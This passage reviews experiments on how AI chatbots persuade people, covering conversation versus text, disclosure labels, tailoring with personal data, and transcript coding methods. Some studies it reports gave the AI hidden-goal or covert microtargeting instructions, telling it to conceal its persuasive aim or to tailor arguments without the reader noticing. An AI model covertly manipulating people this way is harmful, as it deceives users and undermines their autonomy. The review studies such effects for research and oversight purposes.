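To test whether conversation itself persuades people, researchers need to keep the content the same across formats. Alavi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Games That Teach, Chats That Convince*, did this on a small scale. They wrote five arguments for recycling and five for public transport, each with a supporting fact. Participants received the five arguments on one topic through an essay, a chat or a text-based game. In the chat and the game, software tracked which facts had come up and steered the AI towards the rest.

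Of the 14 people in the chat group, 11 said afterwards that the topic had become more important to them, compared with 4 of the 14 who read the essay (p = .012). Four people in each of these two groups said they were more likely to act. The whole experiment had 43 participants, so it could detect only very large differences.

People also judged their own change after the fact, and someone who enjoyed the chat may have reported more change than took place. Self-reports of learning were misleading, since the game group said they had learned less than the essay group but scored higher on a quiz the next day. Alavi and colleagues also matched the facts but not the time people spent or the total number of words.

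A larger experiment could separate the parts of a conversation with four arms:

| Arm | Text, claims and time | Participant writes replies | AI answers the replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short message | Less | No | No |
| Long message | Same as live conversation | No | No |
| Scripted conversation | Same as live conversation | Yes | No |
| Live conversation | Set by the exchange | Yes | Yes |

Each row after the first adds one part. To match the arms, the researchers could pair every reader with someone who had a live conversation on the same issue. The reader would get a text with as many words and factual claims as that conversation, and it would stay on screen for as long as the conversation lasted. In the scripted conversation, the AI would send the next part of a prepared argument whatever the person wrote.

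People in the scripted arm may resent a partner who ignores their replies. Part of the live conversation's apparent advantage would then come from avoiding that irritation. Prepared messages that acknowledge a reply in general terms would reduce the problem, but they would also make the script slightly responsive.

The sample size needed depends on how much each part contributes to the advantage. If outcomes vary with a standard deviation of 20 points and a single part accounts for a 3-point advantage, about 700 people per arm would give 80% power to detect it. If three parts contribute 1 point each, the experiment needs about 6,300 people per arm, or 25,000 in total. That is a large sample, but *The Levers of Political Persuasion* had about three times as many participants.

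Another option is to have one group talk with the AI and each member of a second group read one of those conversations in full. Both groups see the same AI replies, but the readers write nothing and the replies answer someone else's objections. Some readers would happen to share those objections. If the transcript persuaded those readers as much as the live conversation persuaded the original participants, the AI's answers would matter more than taking part. No published experiment appears to have tested AI persuasion this way.

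A replayed transcript also shows how another person reacted, which can influence the reader. In *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025), some participants discussed eating habits with an AI persuader and an AI companion that the persuader was also trying to convince. In the groups that began with an icebreaker, participants' attitudes changed significantly more when the companion was persuaded than when it wasn't. They changed less with an unpersuaded companion than with no companion. Researchers who replay transcripts would therefore have to choose them regardless of how the original conversation ended, or remove any concessions.

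### An AI that seems human

The remaining part of interactivity is what people believe about their partner, which researchers can vary while keeping the source of the replies the same. In *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025), an AI argued against a conspiracy theory or another poorly supported belief in conversations with 955 people. The researchers varied whether the instructions presented the partner as an AI tool or a human expert, and whether the AI wrote in a human-like conversational tone.

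The conversations reduced belief in every condition, and the conditions did not differ significantly. Boissin and colleagues conclude that the effect does not rely on the messenger being an AI, which is well supported because people who believed they were talking to a human also changed their minds. It is less clear whether the label makes a modest difference. In *Just the Facts*, changes in belief had a standard deviation of about 20 points. If outcomes varied that much here, comparing two halves of 955 people would give 80% power only for differences of about 3.6 points or more, which is as large as the whole advantage of conversation in the UK experiments.

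Tomaino (2026), in *From People to Prompts*, describes experiments in which the label did matter. Participants discussed a question of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening, with a partner they believed was either a chatbot or another participant. In both cases, a language model wrote the replies and argued against the participant's initial view. People who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their opinions more.

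In pilot studies, people described AI as less open to persuasion than humans, often because its opinions seemed fixed or not genuinely held. Tomaino infers that they saw little point in arguing with it. The experiments randomized the label, so they show that the label affected both how much people argued and how much they were persuaded. It is harder to establish that arguing less caused the extra persuasion, because people chose how much to argue.

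The results may differ because the two sets of experiments contrasted the AI with different human partners. Boissin and colleagues used a human expert, whose authority could offset any greater urge to argue with a person. Tomaino used another participant. The topics also differed, and people may find it easier to think of counterarguments about exercise than to counter detailed evidence on a conspiracy theory.

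The effect of a chatbot's tone, like that of its identity, depends on which outcome is measured. In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar randomly assigned 477 people to a health chatbot with either a more or a less conversational style, crossed with four ways of offering a fact-check. Each person submitted one question from a prepared list and received a false answer, such as that ginger can treat cancer better than chemotherapy. The more conversational style increased trust in the chatbot.

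This experiment varied only the manner of a single reply. Nobody raised an objection or received a second answer, so the result can't show what a longer exchange adds. The experiment also measured trust in one answer to a health question, which is different from giving up a belief after three rounds of argument. That difference may explain why Boissin and colleagues detected no effect of tone.

### An AI with a known purpose

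In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) tested two kinds of disclosure with 1,500 UK adults in July 2026. All participants talked with the same chatbot, which argued for a policy using the information prompt from the 2025 experiments. One group saw no disclosure, another saw a prominent label identifying the AI, and a third saw both the label and the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for, its method and the order to conceal its goal.

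| Disclosure | Shift towards the AI's position |
|---|---|
| None | 12.6 points |
| AI label | 13.1 points |
| AI label and instructions | 6.3 points |

The label made almost no difference, and the researchers ruled out an effect larger than 3.7 points in either direction. But 98–99% of people in every group knew they had talked with a chatbot, so the label gave them no new information. The result is useful to regulators because the European Union began requiring such notices in August 2026. It doesn't contradict Tomaino, whose participants held different beliefs about their partner.

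Revealing the instructions cut persuasion by 6.8 points compared with the label alone (95% interval 4.4 to 9.3). The simpler warning in *Just the Facts* had a much smaller estimated effect, although that estimate was imprecise. The fuller disclosure may have worked better because it revealed an instruction to hide the goal, which makes a persuader look dishonest as well as determined. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr note that they can't separate the effects of the purpose, the method and the concealment.

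People who saw the instructions wrote slightly more messages than people who saw no disclosure (3.4 compared with 3.0) and spent longer in the conversation, but changed their minds only half as much. They also reported arguing back more, in their heads or in the chat, and rated the chatbot as colder and more manipulative. More interaction does not always persuade people more, because they can use their turns to argue back.

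## Does tailoring the argument to the person add anything?

In a conversation, an AI can respond to whatever a person says. A campaign can also give the AI information about each person beforehand, such as their age, politics or values, and tell it to tailor its arguments accordingly. In the largest experiments, on British political issues, this information made the AI less than half a percentage point more persuasive on average. Some smaller experiments found bigger benefits, but the best-known result compares an AI that had personal data with human persuaders who had none, so it doesn't isolate the effect of tailoring.

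### Three meanings of personalization

Researchers use the word "personalization" for three different things:

- giving the model profile data, such as the person's age, job or personality scores
- giving the model the person's stated view on the issue and their reasons for it
- letting the model reply to what the person says in the chat

Tailoring here means using profile data or stated views that the researcher supplies to the model. An untailored AI can still address a person's objections in a live conversation. The conversation may also reveal much of what a profile would contain, because people often mention their jobs, families and politics when they explain their opinions. Comparing tailored with untailored conversations therefore measures only what the supplied data adds, and responding to the person may matter a great deal even if that data adds very little.

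In the 2024 conspiracy trial, the AI received each believer's stated reasons in every persuasive conversation. Yazan and colleagues point out that such a trial can't show whether the AI persuaded people because of the tailoring. They also report that in election research by Lin and colleagues, an analysis after three experiments identified personalization as the most effective strategy, but a fourth experiment, which included an untailored group, found no significant difference between tailored and untailored conversations.

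### A debate with GPT-4 or with a person

In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), Americans debated online with either another participant or GPT-4. The opponent was given either no information about the participant or six facts: gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. The topics, such as whether students should have to wear school uniforms, were divided into three groups by how strong people's opinions on them usually are. This makes 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 cells, with 50 debates in each. The 900 participants include both people in each human-human debate.

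Participants argued for a randomly assigned side, whatever they believed, and rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate. The outcome was the odds of a final rating closer to the opponent's side, adjusted for the first rating. An 81.2% increase in these odds would, for example, raise a 50% chance to 64%.

The table combines the three groups of topics. Each figure compares the odds with those for a human opponent who had no data, with a 95% confidence interval.

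| | Opponent had no data | Opponent had data |
|---|---|---|
| **Human** | Baseline (300 people) | −15.7% (−42.2 to 23.0; 150 people) |
| **GPT-4** | +21.9% (−16.2 to 77.3; 150 people) | +81.2% (26.0 to 160.7; 150 people) |

The headline 81.2% increase in the odds compares GPT-4 with personal data to a human without it, so it combines the effect of replacing the human with the effect of providing the data. Replacing the human with GPT-4 multiplied the odds by 1.219, and giving GPT-4 the data multiplied them by a further 1.487, for a combined factor of 1.81.

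The effect of tailoring is the difference between GPT-4 with data and GPT-4 without data, a 48.7% increase in the odds. The interval runs from −2.9% to 127.6%, so it includes both a slight decrease and more than a doubling. The article originally gave a p-value of .04 and concluded that tailoring made GPT-4 more persuasive. In September 2026, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues corrected the p-value to .07 in *Author Correction* and wrote that this comparison alone can't establish a benefit.

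They kept their conclusion that GPT-4 used personal information more effectively than humans did. Data multiplied the odds by 1.487 for GPT-4 and by 0.843 for humans, a ratio of about 1.8. The approximate 95% interval for that ratio, calculated from the published intervals, runs from 1.0 to 3.1, so the evidence for an interaction between the data and the type of opponent is borderline. The human debaters also got no extra time to read the data and work out how to use it, so GPT-4's advantage may have been speed.

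### Three ways of tailoring a political conversation

*The Levers of Political Persuasion* provides a much more precise estimate. Hackenburg and colleagues tailored conversations in three ways:

- They added the participant's initial rating of the issue, and a written explanation of it, to the model's prompt.
- They fine-tuned models on dialogues that came with these stated views and nine demographic and political facts, such as age, ideology and party.
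- They gave the same information to the reward model that picked the replies.

Tailoring increased persuasion by an average of 0.43 percentage points (95% interval 0.22 to 0.64) across methods and experiments, with more precise estimates given more weight. No tailoring method added more than 1 point in any experiment. The average condition shifted opinion by 9.4 points, so tailoring accounted for less than a twentieth of a typical effect. Compared with the basic prompt, instructing the AI to use facts and evidence increased persuasion by about five times as much as tailoring did.

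The average combines a prompt method that supplied only participants' stated views with two methods that also supplied profile data. The stated views may have added little because participants could give the same reasons in the chat, where every model could answer them. This explanation is less convincing for the demographic facts in the profile data, which people may not mention.

An ordinary experiment is too small to reliably detect an effect this size. If outcomes have a standard deviation of 20 points, detecting a difference of 0.43 points with 80% power takes about 34,000 people per arm. Salvi and colleagues had 150 people in each of the two GPT-4 groups. Their estimate is consistent with the British one, because its interval includes a tiny benefit, but it is too imprecise to confirm it.

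### Why a wrong profile can be a better control than no profile

An earlier experiment on written messages shows another difficulty. *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) randomly assigned 8,587 Americans to a control group that read no message or to one of three groups that read a 200-word message by GPT-4. GPT-4 had correct facts about the reader, such as age, religion, occupation and party, for the first group, incorrect facts for the second, and none for the third. The table gives each group's shift in opinion relative to the control group, in percentage points.

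| Issue | Correct profile | Wrong profile | No profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 8.02 | 8.03 | 6.37 |
| Sanctions on China | 7.29 | 4.21 | 11.94 |
| Support for NATO | 5.62 | 0.96 | 8.37 |
| Renewable energy | 0.41 | 0.14 | 1.07 |
| Weighted average | 4.83 | 3.12 | 6.20 |

On average, messages with a correct profile were 1.4 points less persuasive than messages with no profile, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = .226). This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of fitting a message to the reader, because the prompts differed in more than the profile. When GPT-4 had a profile, it also had to act as an expert in microtargeting, build its argument around the person's attributes, and avoid letting the reader notice, whereas without a profile it only had to write a persuasive message.

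Those extra instructions could have made the messages worse, for example by leading GPT-4 to use an argument that seemed to suit a 60-year-old churchgoer instead of its strongest general argument. This loss could have hidden a benefit from tailoring by cancelling it out.

Comparing correct-profile messages with wrong-profile ones avoids this problem, because GPT-4 wrote both with the same prompt and the same amount of personal detail, and only the accuracy of the details differed. Messages written from correct profiles were 1.7 points more persuasive than those written from wrong ones (approximate 95% interval −0.6 to 4.1). Wrong-profile messages were 3.1 points less persuasive than messages written without a profile (p = .016). So a correct profile may have helped, but the overall approach of writing for a particular kind of person did not.

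A wrong profile can make a message less persuasive than a generic one. A Democrat, for example, may respond worse to an appeal meant for a Republican than to one written for a general audience. Part of the 1.7 points could therefore come from avoiding a bad match rather than from any advantage of a good one. An additional group could separate the two effects if GPT-4 received the same microtargeting prompt with an uninformative profile.

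*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence that the instructions matter. In this Google DeepMind experiment, 992 people talked with an AI about their relationships on five consecutive days. One group's AI received summaries of the earlier conversations. On the first day there was nothing to summarize, so that AI differed from the untailored one only in its instructions on using personal information. Yet on that day its users reported taking up its advice less than users of the untailored AI did, by about a third of a standard deviation. Without the first-day measurement, the researchers might have attributed this difference to the summaries.

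### Would better data help?

GPT-4 may have been given the wrong kind of information. Teeny and Matz argued that demographics are too superficial and that tailoring should use psychological characteristics. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) agreed that their own result doesn't rule out effective AI tailoring. But they defended using demographics because they strongly shape political attitudes and campaigns can obtain them.

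Their first experiment provides little evidence that more of the same data would help. GPT-4 used between one and nine attributes per correct profile, and each additional attribute increased persuasion by a nonsignificant 0.13 points (p = .20). Argyle and colleagues likewise found that messages written for the reader's background and politics were not clearly more persuasive than generic ones.

In an experiment in China, *Personalized Persuasion Through Conversational AI* (Xi, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) had 813 people discuss genetically modified food with the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3. The model received each person's demographics, their perceptions of the risks, both, or neither. Participants rated their attitudes on a seven-point scale before and after the conversation.

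Attitudes became more favourable in all four groups, by an average of 0.85 points on the seven-point scale. The table compares the tailored groups with the untailored one, in the same points, using estimates from the researchers' statistical model.

| Information in the prompt | Difference before the chat | Difference after the chat | Extra improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographics | −0.034 | 0.026 | 0.060 (p = .494) |
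| Risk perceptions | −0.099 | 0.008 | 0.107 (p = .222) |
| Both | −0.156 | 0.037 | 0.193 (p = .031) |

Xi and colleagues conclude that tailoring helps only when it combines both kinds of information, but a comparison of the four groups in their 2×2 design gives no sign that either kind needs the other. If the two worked independently, having both would add 0.060 + 0.107 = 0.167 points. The actual figure was 0.193, so the interaction is 0.026, with an approximate interval from −0.22 to 0.27. The combined group reached significance because two small estimates added up to a larger one.

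Even the benefit of the combination is doubtful. The p-value of .031 would not be significant after correcting for three comparisons. The combined group also happened to start with the least favourable attitudes and ended almost level with the untailored group, so regression to the mean may explain part of the extra improvement.

Even the untailored conversations in this experiment were fairly personal, because every participant began by telling the AI about their own concerns, such as effects on health or the environment. Also telling the model how risky the participant considered the food may have added little.

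### When personal facts bear on the decision

The clearest benefit of tailoring appears in *Annie, Are You Okay?* (Rahman, Cowan and Desai, 2026), an experiment on investment advice. In it, 240 people ranked three drug companies' shares as long-term investments, discussed them with GPT-5.4, and ranked them again. In advance, the researchers assigned the AI a ranking to argue for, using each of the six possible orders equally often. In half of the conversations, the AI also used a detailed profile of the person, including occupation, income, household, location and values.

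All the AIs had the participant's initial ranking and reasons, used the same evidence about the companies, and followed the same six steps of argument. The comparison therefore comes close to isolating the effect of the profile data. With the profile, 59.2% of participants changed their ranking, compared with 35.0% without it, and the odds of moving further towards the AI's ranking roughly doubled (odds ratio 2.04, 95% interval 1.23 to 3.38). The 2×2 design also varied whether the AI matched its manner of speaking to the participant's personality, but this matching had no reliable effect on the rankings.

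People who received tailored arguments felt more influenced but did not rate the AI as significantly more trustworthy, intelligent or correct. A company that relied on user ratings to check for undue influence could miss an effect like this.

The AI had to mention a concrete fact about the person's life in every reply, so the result could come from better-fitting arguments or simply from people hearing about themselves. A control could have the AI mention true facts about the person without connecting them to the argument. This would be better than giving the AI a wrong profile, because a teacher would notice at once if the AI referred to her work as an electrician. Hackenburg and Margetts could use wrong profiles because their messages kept the personal details hidden.

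Yazan and colleagues used the same model and found the opposite in one comparison. When their neutral assistant explained the flood-barrier project through the participant's work or hobbies, it became 7.1 points less persuasive (p = .033). With a warm assistant, the same tailoring added about 4 points. Averaged over both assistants, tailoring changed persuasion by about −1.4 points (approximate interval −6 to 3), so there is no clear overall benefit or harm.

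The two experiments may have had different results because the personal facts were relevant to the argument in only one of them. An investor's age and income are good reasons to prefer one share to another, since they affect how long the investor can wait and how much they can afford to lose. A love of cooking has no bearing on whether a city is setting aside too much money for flood risks. Yazan and colleagues suggest that mentioning such facts diluted the argument, because it made the answers about 21 words longer without adding anything about the budget.

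Rahman and colleagues also deliberately used three similarly attractive shares, so a little persuasion could change how people ranked them. People may be harder to persuade on a political question they have argued about for years. Researchers could test whether relevance matters by keeping the decision the same and varying whether the personal facts are relevant to it.

### Memory across several days

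Commercial chatbots can use far more information about a person than a short questionnaire provides. Rahman and colleagues note that in June 2026, ChatGPT began letting users connect their financial accounts and save "financial memories". Few experiments have tested what a model can do with information that builds up over time.

Akbulut and colleagues come closest, although they studied advice and not persuasion towards a chosen position. They compared people whose AI remembered earlier conversations, people whose AI received a summary of their answers to a long questionnaire, and people whose AI had no personal information. People noticed the tailoring, but after five days neither kind of tailoring had significantly increased how close they felt to the AI or how many of its impossible suggestions they accepted in a test of overreliance. People in all three groups did grow closer to the AI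 over the five days.

One possible exception is that, in the same test, people whose AI had a memory accepted slightly more of its plausible suggestions than people with the untailored AI (p = .027). The researchers had not planned this analysis in advance or corrected it for the number of outcomes, so it is a lead for further research. The test also lasted only five days, while someone may use a chatbot for months.

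### What a small average effect leaves open

Tailoring is very unlikely to have a large average benefit for the methods, models and British political issues that Hackenburg and colleagues tested. The estimated benefit is 0.43 points, and the upper end of the interval is 0.64, so even a benefit of 1 point would fit the data poorly.

Tailoring could have a small average effect and still have a large effect on some people. If it made the AI 4.3 points more persuasive for one person in ten and changed nothing for the rest, the average would be 0.43 points. The average would be almost the same if tailoring added 5 points for 54% of people and subtracted 5 for the other 46%, perhaps because those people found it intrusive. Distinguishing these cases would require testing whether the effect differs between groups.

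In a 2024 experiment, Hackenburg and Margetts tested whether tailoring worked better on some groups than others. Tailored messages persuaded people aged 46 or older more than younger people, but the effect of tailoring did not differ significantly by gender, education, party, religion or political engagement. One significant result among so many comparisons is weak evidence, and nobody appears to have retested the age difference in conversations.

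The small effect is also weak evidence about how much tailoring to stated views matters for unusual beliefs. An AI can guess most objections to a tax rise, but it can't easily guess which photograph convinced someone that the moon landing was faked. A direct test would withhold people's reasons from the AI at the start and measure how much of the effect returned once they raised those reasons in the chat.

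Finally, besides tailoring the wording of an argument, a campaign could use personal data to pick the issue on which each person is most likely to change their mind, or to decide whom to contact at all. Salvi and colleagues assigned debate topics at random, and Hackenburg and Margetts did the same with the issues in their messages, so neither study tested choosing issues this way.

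## What can be learned from coding the transcripts afterwards?

Most of these experiments produced transcripts of everything the AI and the participant wrote. Researchers can search them for features that nobody randomized, such as politeness, and see which are correlated with larger changes in belief. This costs much less than a new experiment and works well for finding out what the AI did, but it is poor evidence of what persuaded people, because each participant helps write their own transcript.

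### Turning conversations into numbers

Researchers code transcripts by defining a set of features and having people or a language model label each conversation for them. They then test whether the labels predict changes in belief.

In the largest example, *The Levers of Political Persuasion*, Hackenburg and colleagues had GPT-4o extract every fact-checkable claim from 668,823 AI messages, and it found 466,769. A version of GPT-4o with web search then rated each claim from 0 (completely inaccurate) to 100 (completely accurate), with a short justification and links to any sources it used. The average rating was 77, and 81% of claims scored above 50, the researchers' threshold for counting a claim as accurate.

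To check these results, the researchers hired two professional fact-checkers to assess 198 of the messages. The model's answers correlated with the average of the checkers' answers at 0.87 for the number of claims (95% interval 0.84 to 0.90) and 0.84 for accuracy (0.79 to 0.88).

Both correlations are high, but consistent overcounting or undercounting would not lower them. A model that found exactly half the claims in every message would still correlate perfectly with the true counts. The researchers also chose the 198 messages so that the number of claims was spread evenly from 0 to 10, whereas the average message in the study had 0.7. This made the counts vary more than usual, which tends to raise a correlation, so agreement on typical messages may have been lower. All 198 came from the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, so the check doesn't show how well the method worked on messages from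 other models.

### Twenty-seven strategies in an election study

Lin and colleagues coded the persuasion strategies the AI used in their election experiments. They took 15 strategies from a published review of political persuasion, leaving out those that didn't apply, such as ones that depend on who delivers the message. They also asked OpenAI's o1 model how it would persuade a voter, and kept 16 of its 18 suggestions. Four strategies were on both lists, so the final list had 27, including storytelling, name-calling and stirring up anger. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 separately scored how much the AI used each strategy in a conversation, as 0, 0.5 or 1.

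In an experiment before the 2024 US presidential election, 2,306 Americans talked with an AI that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* (2025), the peer-review file published with the article, reports that the AI was more persuasive in conversations where it was polite, gave facts and evidence, and responded to the person's own beliefs and concerns. Provoking anger and attacking the other side did not have the same association with persuasion.

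Lin and colleagues rejected two suggested strategies, one of which was answering objections. An AI can answer many objections only if the participant raises many, and someone who does so is probably hard to persuade. They therefore called this strategy "extremely endogenous", meaning its use depends heavily on what happens in the conversation. The same problem affects some of the strategies they kept. For example, an AI can respond more closely to someone who explains their concerns in detail, who may also be more willing to think about the reply.

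### How participants shape what the AI writes

Suppose that half of the participants are curious. They ask follow-up questions, the AI makes 12 factual claims in reply, and their opinions shift by 10 points. The other half ask few questions, hear 4 claims and shift by 4 points. Across all the conversations, each extra claim is associated with an extra 0.75 points of opinion shift. But curiosity might explain the whole difference, in which case giving everyone more claims would not make the AI more persuasive.

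The bias can also work in the opposite direction and make facts seem to reduce the AI's persuasiveness. A sceptical participant may keep demanding evidence without changing their mind, while someone who agrees after the first reply gives the AI no reason to continue arguing. Friendly remarks might seem to help because the AI makes them once the person has agreed.

Adjusting for age, politics and initial opinion removes only the bias that these measures capture. Before the conversation, researchers rarely measure participants' curiosity or willingness to reconsider.

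The AI's output seems to vary with the participant. Lin and colleagues ran an experiment with 501 people on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalize psychedelics. The AI's claims scored 5.5 points higher for accuracy when it talked with people who strongly supported or opposed the measure than with people who had weaker views (95% interval 3.7 to 7.4). Comparing more and less accurate conversations would therefore partly mean comparing people with strong and weak views.

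Lin and colleagues found no association between accuracy and persuasion in their election conversations, but they warned that they had not randomized accuracy. They were right to be cautious, because differences between participants can hide a real effect as well as create a false one. In the later conspiracy experiments, the truth-only instruction made the AI less persuasive when it promoted conspiracies.

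### Why analysing only engaged participants makes it worse

The treatment affects how much people engage. If researchers exclude people who barely took part, on the grounds that they hardly received the treatment, they can create a difference between arms that were equally persuasive.

Suppose a facts prompt and a stories prompt are equally persuasive. Each shifts open-minded people by 10 points and stubborn people by 2, however long they stay. If each arm has equal numbers of both, the average shift in each is 6 points. Now suppose the stubborn people find the facts tedious and leave after two turns, while everyone stays for the stories. Among long conversations, the facts arm contains only open-minded people and averages 10 points, while the stories arm still averages 6. Comparing only long conversations therefore makes the facts prompt look 4 points better, even though the two are equally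 persuasive.

In the British experiments, participants could leave at any point between the second and tenth turns, so an analysis of long conversations would have this problem. Lin and colleagues avoided some of it by giving everyone three rounds. But 151 of the 2,457 people who started the US experiment did not finish it, and the software did not save partial conversations, so the transcripts don't include what the AI wrote to people who quit partway through.

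A measure can also exclude conversations by accident. Hackenburg and colleagues calculated the share of claims that were accurate, which is undefined for a conversation with no claims. If an AI instructed to tell stories gives facts only when a participant asks for them, the measure will cover only the participants in that arm who asked, an unusual group.

### The reviewers' objection

An anonymous reviewer of *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* objected to its strategy analysis because "simply observing 'the AI used X strategy' is correlational", and asked for an experiment that randomly assigned the strategies.

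Lin and colleagues responded by adding the Canadian and Polish experiments, including their no-facts arms. Personalization had strongly predicted persuasion in the US conversations, but in Poland, instructing the AI not to personalize had no significant effect on candidate preference. After a further round of review, they labelled the strategy correlations "post hoc", meaning they had not planned the analysis in advance.

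In Poland, the coding and the experiment agreed, since personalization was not strongly correlated with persuasion in the ordinary conversations either. The Polish result therefore does not prove that the American correlation was misleading. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that personalization may matter in a US presidential election but not in a Polish one, and that the US correlation may instead reflect the kind of people who received more personal replies. An American experiment with an arm that rules out personalization could distinguish these explanations.

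The new experiments also tested only a few of the 27 strategies. Politeness was associated with persuasion in the US, but no experimental arm removed it, and Lin and colleagues left its effect for future research to test.

In their signed review, Alessandro Nai and Chiara Vargiu called the list of strategies "a bit like a hodgepodge" and pointed out that several concern politeness, including empathetic listening and, in reverse, being pushy. Such overlap makes a regression hard to interpret. If an AI is nearly always polite when it listens empathetically, the data contain little information about which of the two matters, and small changes in the sample can shift the estimated effect from one to the other. If the AI is equally polite in every conversation, the analysis can't detect any effect of politeness, however large.

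### Measuring the effect of an instruction

Coding is much more reliable as a manipulation check, because random assignment balances the participants' influence across the arms.

Nai and Vargiu had also asked whether the AI was polite and factual because its prompt told it to be. Lin and colleagues tested this in Poland with an arm in which the AI was told to persuade but not how. In the coded transcripts, this AI used almost the same strategies as the one with the full prompt, except that it told fewer stories. These models therefore seem to persuade politely and with facts by default. The AI without advice was 1.8 points less persuasive, with an interval from 6.3 points less to 2.7 points more, so the advice may still have helped.

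Coding can also reveal unintended effects. The instruction not to personalize made the AI listen less empathetically, build less rapport, and use fewer stories and relatable hypothetical examples. Checking only whether personalization had fallen would have missed these changes.

The claim-checking in *The Levers of Political Persuasion* also showed that asking an AI for facts can make its claims less accurate. With the information prompt, 62% of the claims made by the March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% under the other prompts. The information prompt also increased persuasion, but the persuasion results alone would not have shown the drop in accuracy.

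Hackenburg and colleagues also used random assignment to study the link between claims and persuasion. They averaged the number of claims and the opinion after the conversation for each of the eight prompts, then compared these averages instead of individual conversations. Curious people were about equally common under every prompt, so their presence alone could not produce a correlation between the averages. That correlation was 0.76, with a very wide interval (0.05 to 0.99), and each additional claim was associated with 0.30 points more persuasion (0.23 to 0.38).

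Comparing averages does not remove all of the participants' influence. If a prompt makes the conversation more interesting, people may stay longer and hear more claims. Researchers could avoid this by counting claims only in the AI's first two replies, since everyone had to stay for at least two turns. But the prompts changed more than the number of claims, so even this count would not show that the claims themselves persuaded people.

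Researchers could also randomize individual replies. In the British experiments, the reward model selected from at least 12 possible replies at each turn. If researchers instead sent one of these at random, chance would determine whether a participant received a reply with more claims or fewer. If two participants had the same set of possible replies, their personalities could no longer explain why one received more claims than the other, though the replies would still differ in other ways.

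### When the coding model makes mistakes

Even if participants had no influence on the transcripts, labeling errors could make the estimates wrong. Random errors in counting claims usually make the claims' estimated effect too small. In an analysis of individual messages, a correlation of 0.87 between the model's counts and the professional checkers' counts would shrink the estimated effect of a claim to about 76% (0.87²) of its true size, if the checkers' counts were exactly right and the model's errors were purely random.

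Errors related to the outcome are more dangerous, because they can make an effect appear where none exists. A model that codes a whole transcript also reads the participant's replies. If someone ends by thanking the AI for changing their mind, the model may be more likely to label the AI as empathetic.

Suppose that 500 people were persuaded and 500 were not, and that the AI was truly empathetic in 250 conversations from each group. Empathy is then unrelated to persuasion. The coding model labels 900 of the 1,000 conversations correctly, but it wrongly labels 50 conversations with persuaded people as empathetic and 50 with unpersuaded people as not empathetic.

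| | Truly empathetic | Labelled empathetic |
|---|---|---|
| **500 persuaded people** | 250 | 300 |
| **500 unpersuaded people** | 250 | 200 |

According to the labels, 60% of people who had an empathetic conversation were persuaded (300 of 500), compared with 40% of the others (200 of 500). The model is right 90% of the time, but its errors produce this 20-percentage-point gap. Coding more conversations would only make the false result look more certain.

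Researchers can correct the problem by having people label a random subsample by hand. Let M be the model's label for a conversation (1 for empathetic, 0 for not), H the label given by hand, and π the probability of choosing that conversation for hand-labelling. The corrected value is:

- M, if nobody labelled the conversation by hand
- M + (H − M)/π, if somebody did

In the example, suppose researchers choose each conversation with a probability of 0.2. Among persuaded people, the model wrongly labelled 50 conversations as empathetic, and the subsample will include 10 of these on average. Each has H − M = −1, so it lowers the total by 1/0.2 = 5. The 10 errors lower it by 50, from 300 to the true 250. In the other group, 10 missed cases raise the total from 200 to 250, so the false relationship disappears.

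Naoki Egami and colleagues call this approach design-based supervised learning. It requires no assumption about when the model makes mistakes, because the random subsample shows how often they occur in each group. In a regression on the number of claims, researchers would apply the same correction to the averages that the regression uses, such as the average product of claim count and belief change.

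The correction makes the estimates less precise. The subsample might include 7 or 13 of the 50 errors instead of 10, so the corrected share of empathetic conversations in each group would typically be wrong by about 3 percentage points. Labelling more conversations by hand, or using a more accurate model, would reduce this error. The method also requires correct hand labels, which are harder to ensure for empathy than for a count of claims.

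The 198 messages that the professional fact-checkers assessed could not be used to correct the results of the British experiments in this way. That correction requires every message to have a known chance of selection, but messages from most of the models had none. If GPT-4o was worse at judging claims by newer models, for example because those claims concerned more recent events, the sample could not show it.

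Even if the labels were correct, participants' influence on the conversation would still be a problem. Curious people could draw out more claims and also change their minds more for reasons unrelated to those claims.

### How believers resisted

Researchers can also analyse transcripts qualitatively. In *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation*, Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026) describe their reanalysis of the conversations from the 2024 conspiracy trial. They combined statistical modelling with a close reading of how participants responded to the AI, and found that resistance was especially important among the participants most invested in their conspiracy theory.

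Some of these people treated the AI as naive. One wrote, "You interpret everything as sunshine and rainbows but the world is much darker." Another would not accept official government sources as proof of transparency. Some argued that liberals programme all AI chatbots. Of those who said the AI had not convinced them, some just reported that they had not changed their minds, while others were angry at having to argue with a machine.

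Wardle and colleagues call this negative anthropomorphism, which means attributing unfavourable human qualities, such as gullibility, to a machine. They suggest it can make people dismiss an argument however good it is. This is plausible, but the remarks may also result from failed persuasion. Someone determined to keep a belief needs a reason to reject the AI's evidence, and the AI's supposed gullibility is one. Asking people what they think of AI before the conversation, as Wardle and colleagues recommend, would at least show whether the low opinion of AI came before the failed persuasion.

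They also worry that the conversation may have strengthened some people's beliefs. Angry messages can't show this, but the ratings could provide evidence. Some people's ratings would rise by chance in any group, so researchers would need to test whether increases were more common after the persuasive conversation than after the control one.

The reanalysis also found that the AI often used motivational interviewing techniques, such as asking open-ended questions and summarizing what the person had written, although its prompt did not mention them. This doesn't show that the techniques helped, and the motivational interview that Argyle and colleagues tested was often the weakest of their treatments.

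A randomized trial can estimate the average effect of talking with the AI even if, as Wardle and colleagues argue, it can't control the treatment when every conversation takes its own course. That average includes all the courses a conversation might take.

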